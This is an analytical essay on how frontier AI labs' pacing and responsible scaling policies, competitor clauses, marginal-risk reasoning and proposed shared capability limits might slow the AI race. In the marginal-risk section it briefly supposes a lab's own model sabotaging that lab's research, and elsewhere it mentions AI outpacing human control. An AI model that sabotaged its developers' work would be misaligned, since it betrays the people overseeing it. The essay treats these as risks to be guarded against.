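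The table also suggests that the forecasts for the 14-day rule are somewhat high. For his longer waiting periods, Lifland says he generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier, which could mean a few large steps a year. The 14-day estimates also assume the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. Amodei proposed the 60- to 90-day waiting periods for legislation, and Anthropic has not adopted them.

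All of these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland describes his as medians of wide distributions. The agreement between his results and Gould and Bostock's adds little confidence, because both depend on the same underlying model and any mistake in it would affect both. Changing one assumption can also move the projected dates considerably. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures model that splits good research judgment into two skills: picking small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, and knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. AI can practice the first because the answer soon becomes clear, but the second is much harder to learn from feedback. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model projects that it can automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the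 date moves to February 2029.

A 20-month change in the forecast is far larger than any delay in the table, but it needn't change the estimated delays by as much. In the approximation above, the days lost depend on how much AI speeds up research in total, not on how long the speedup takes. A 14-day wait might still delay a slower takeoff by about four weeks, but that would be a much smaller fraction of the time remaining.

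If Naam is right that AI does far less in real research than the charts suggest, the waiting period currently slows research even less. Its effect would become noticeable only as the models became more useful, which is how a rule like this is supposed to work. Amodei similarly describes it as a control rod for the automation of AI research.

Tadepalli's formula can give a rough estimate of the staff move's effect, but the result depends on the size of Anthropic's research staff, which is not available. If the 100 people were a tenth of those doing capability research, research would slow by a little under 6 percent, or about 10 days over six months. If they were a twentieth, it would lose about 5 days. Either loss would exceed Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay, which got most of the press coverage. The true effect could be larger, because several senior leaders moved too, or smaller,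 because AI agents now do much of the work that the formula counts as labor.

### Six weeks against a lead of a few months

Six weeks looks more substantial compared with the gap between the American frontier companies, which Amodei puts at a few months. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be risking nearly half of its lead, which is more than a symbolic step.

This is consistent with the estimate of two or three days, because the two figures measure different losses. Customers choose between finished models, and Anthropic's next large one may arrive six weeks later than it would have. During those weeks a rival could have the best model on sale and gain the revenue and reputation that come with it. But Anthropic's researchers would be only slightly behind where they would otherwise have been, so the delay would add very little time for safety work before they could build a dangerous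 system.

Amodei has suggested that a useful delay would be much longer. In his first essay on pacing, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months, roughly thirteen times as long as the one Anthropic is trying.

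## Whether restraint at one company slows the race

A company that pauses alone directly delays the field by no more than its lead, which is a few months among the American frontier companies. Any larger effect depends on how rivals respond. They might slow down because they have less to copy, or they might overtake the leader and carry on at the same speed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 on the assumption that they would carry on. No leading company has paused long enough to test this, and the clauses about competitors in their policies mostly excuse them from pausing.

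### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic makes its argument in the introduction to version 3.0 of its policy. It has three steps:

1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so a company can't make the world safe just by making its own models safe.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others go ahead without them, the least protected developers set the pace. The one that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
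3. A company should therefore promise unconditionally only what it can achieve alone, and make its stronger commitments depend on what its rivals do.

The claim about overall risk is true, but removing one company's share of that risk can still be worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose that a careful lab has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two less careful labs have a 3 percent chance each, and the three risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97², or about 6.9 percent. If the careful lab stops, the chance falls to about 5.9 percent.

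The pause would do net harm if it raised the other two labs' individual risks from 3 percent to more than about 3.5 percent. If all three labs had started at 3 percent, the other two would have to reach almost 4.5 percent before the pause did net harm. Anthropic's argument for continuing is therefore stronger the more careful Anthropic really is, but a company is badly placed to judge that about itself.

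The argument that a pause would let less careful companies set the pace depends on which company would take the lead. OpenAI's policy now has a firmer condition on training than Anthropic's, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI took the lead, the new leader would not obviously be less careful. The argument is more convincing if the lead would go to a developer that has published no policy.

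Anthropic's argument also leaves out the leader's effect on the pace of AI development. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing to build superintelligence leads its rivals to race too. If so, a pause by the leader would slow its rivals somewhat, though nobody has measured how much.

Whether a pause harms a company's safety research probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic's short pauses in 2026 gave its staff time for safety work. After a year or two without a new model, the company would have less revenue and would be studying systems that its rivals had surpassed.

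A pause might also persuade other people to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund argue that stopping would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led to action on the collective problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, disagrees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risks are low but can't convince others that they are high. He thinks people would mostly see a pause during that period as crying wolf. He allows that pausing alone to sound the alarm might someday be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

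Karnofsky, speaking for himself rather than Anthropic, also says that slowing AI was never a core goal of these policies. He developed the idea with METR in 2023. They wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and increase agreement about the risks. He thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but none of the goals depended on it.

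Karnofsky's account still suggests that the pledge Anthropic dropped would have slowed the company considerably. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protection against states in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

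### If every company waits for the others

Any company can use the argument for conditional promises. OpenAI and Anthropic could each sincerely say that they can't stop because of the other. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a July 2026 petition that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Whether companies can slow the race by promising to stop if the others stop depends on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company prefers to race whatever the others do, so the others have little reason to trust such a promise unless it is enforced. In an assurance game, each company would rather go slowly as long as it can be sure the others will too, so these promises can work if the companies can check on one another.

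Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the race a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. This is a gloomier view than that of many lab employees, who seem to believe they are in an assurance game, since they have asked for tools that would let everyone slow down together. Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and thinks it implausible that the rest of the field would match a slowdown by Anthropic.

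Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but argue that by its own logic, Anthropic must push hard for regulation. In the weeks after the rewrite, they thought it was not pushing hard enough. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would bind every frontier developer.

### The clauses about competitors

These clauses have existed since the policies began. In its 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a company might continue scaling if other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, which the company broadened in 2024.

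Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it starts from more modest safeguards and must add stronger ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The details are in Appendix A of the policy, which covers three scenarios. In the version now in force, Anthropic promises the following:

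- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good.
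- **General upleveling.** A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help terrorists design a new pathogen but was no better at AI research would trigger neither promise to delay.

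OpenAI takes the opposite approach, applying its safeguards by default. It may lower them in a particular area only after rigorously confirming that another developer has a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

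Google DeepMind included a looser reservation in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some of the measures for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's 2025 condition on development also depended on rivals, because it applied only to a model that made a unique contribution to a catastrophe. Under such a rule, the first company to create a dangerous ability might have to stop, while a second company would not.

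### Two cases

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are level, and all three are about to finish models that can automate AI research. Anthropic has no lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. If either rival lacks a strong safety argument, the second doesn't apply either, and Anthropic may continue. It must delay only if both rivals have good safeguards and it does not.

If all three labs adopted Anthropic's second promise and none had a strong safety argument, all three could continue without breaking the promise. The promise helps only after the other labs have acted, so some lab would need another reason to act first.

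OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that the least careful lab would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with two labs at 8 and one at 4. If the two labs at 8 both had OpenAI's clause, both could drop to just above 4, as long as this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. They couldn't go below the third lab, so the clause does prevent a race all the way to the bottom.

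Suppose that Anthropic would finish its model on January 1 and its closest rival would finish on July 1. The promise to delay applies if Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead and no strong argument that the risk is contained. If it counts anything over two months as a significant lead, it could wait until the start of May. The field would then reach that capability up to four months later than it otherwise would, and Anthropic would still be first.

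In practice Anthropic might never have the evidence, because developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside hears about them. A lab that seems six months behind may be closer. The policy also doesn't define "soon", so a rival six months away might count.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | What OpenAI must do in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Level with two rivals, one of them careless | No required delay | Apply its full safeguards, unless it confirms the rival's weakness and meets the three conditions |
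| Level with two careful rivals | Delay until it matches them | Apply its full safeguards |
| Six months ahead | Delay, if the lead is clear, until the risk is contained or the lead shrinks | Apply its full safeguards |
| Six months behind a careless leader | No required delay | As in the first row |

OpenAI has already faced something like the level case. In August 2026, it slowed work on Astra under its Critical condition while Anthropic was close behind or ahead, and it released the model the following month. This shows that a company can keep an unconditional rule in a tight race when the delay is short, but it is weaker evidence that a company would keep one through a year-long delay.

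### Marginal risk

Several of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The idea works well for some dangers and badly for others.

The argument that one company's restraint makes little difference holds for misuse when attackers can choose among models. If two equally capable models without filters are already on sale, a third adds little danger, because anyone who wants help with a weapon can get it from the other two. But each of the three companies can truthfully say this about its own model, even though withdrawing all three would remove the danger.

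Marginal reasoning is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If Anthropic's model sabotages Anthropic's research, the harm is no smaller because OpenAI's model might do the same at OpenAI. The risks add up, as they did in the example of the three labs, and a company that stops removes nearly all of its own share. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to continue with automated AI research, where the worst dangers come from use inside the company.

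Anthropic's policy allows marginal reasoning but adds extra steps. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, its risk report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
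- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

This is a real check, because directors who sign such a report accept responsibility for continuing despite a high risk. But the company's own staff draft the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the decision on whether to continue, also interprets the policy and so can judge whether marginal reasoning played a "major" role. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risks from misalignment and automated research as low, so it had little need for marginal reasoning.

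Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had kept its pause pledge and relied on the old exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they prefer the open change of policy. But the same incentive exists under the new policy, because a low marginal risk can still justify going ahead. The main difference is that the board and the Trust must now agree.

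In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises a public announcement only if it formally lowers its requirements, so outsiders may not learn how much this factor influenced a decision.

### The race to the top

Anthropic responds to the charge that it speeds up the race mainly by arguing that it also spreads good practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", which he defines as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them.

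His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which could mislead the other companies.

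The spread of responsible scaling policies is the best evidence for the claim. Anthropic published the first, and eleven other companies followed. Williams and Freund write that many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe.

But companies had other reasons to publish their policies. Many had promised governments at Seoul that they would, and they later faced legal deadlines. Companies most readily copied the parts that demanded the least of them, such as testing models and describing safeguards. Fewer adopted conditions for halting development, and some of those conditions were vague. Wanting to impress job candidates may be enough to make a company copy a testing program, but probably not a six-month pause.

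Companies can also follow each other in weakening their safety policies. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that OpenAI's 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment". Williams and Freund worried in 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without matching its new risk reports. OpenAI did not use it that way at first. In May 2026, three months after the rewrite, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in August it applied the condition on Critical models. It has been revising the framework since then, and the new text will be a better test of whether it follows Anthropic.

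Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, which is also the one that accelerates the field most. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for companies that are behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to lead, since a company in second place could keep much of the strategy's benefit while doing less to speed up the race. He also considers Anthropic's own safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the benefit is large enough to justify the acceleration.

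### Calls to slow down together

By the middle of 2026, the leading companies were saying publicly that the industry might have to slow down. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released new flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight. That looks hypocritical, but companies that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and refused to go first would also behave this way.

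In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

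The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so leaders of rival companies agreed on the problem. But the statement asks only for the ability to slow down. Someone could sign it and still oppose slowing down, and it commits no company to anything in the meantime. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that he would like labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

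After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios.

Some critics blamed Anthropic itself. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped pause pledge. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Still, the accusation targets the weakest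 part of Anthropic's argument, the assumption that other companies impose the race on it.

Lifland thinks even joint restraint by the American companies would not be enough, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, though he too wants coordination with China.

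On November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay to pretraining, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for all labs. Under the plan, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

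A shared limit would remove the main reason for not stopping alone, because every participant would stop at the same point. It would work only if the labs could measure that point in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is

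exp(average of −ln *p*).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight possible words. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it has tended to improve steadily as developers put more computing power into pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

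Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for a limit meant to slow development. Because reinforcement learning rewards completed tasks, it can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A lab that reached the limit could stop pretraining, move its computing power to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models. A lab could also easily game the limit by making its model look worse at prediction. The labs could add tests of practical skill to the measure, but Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements by August.
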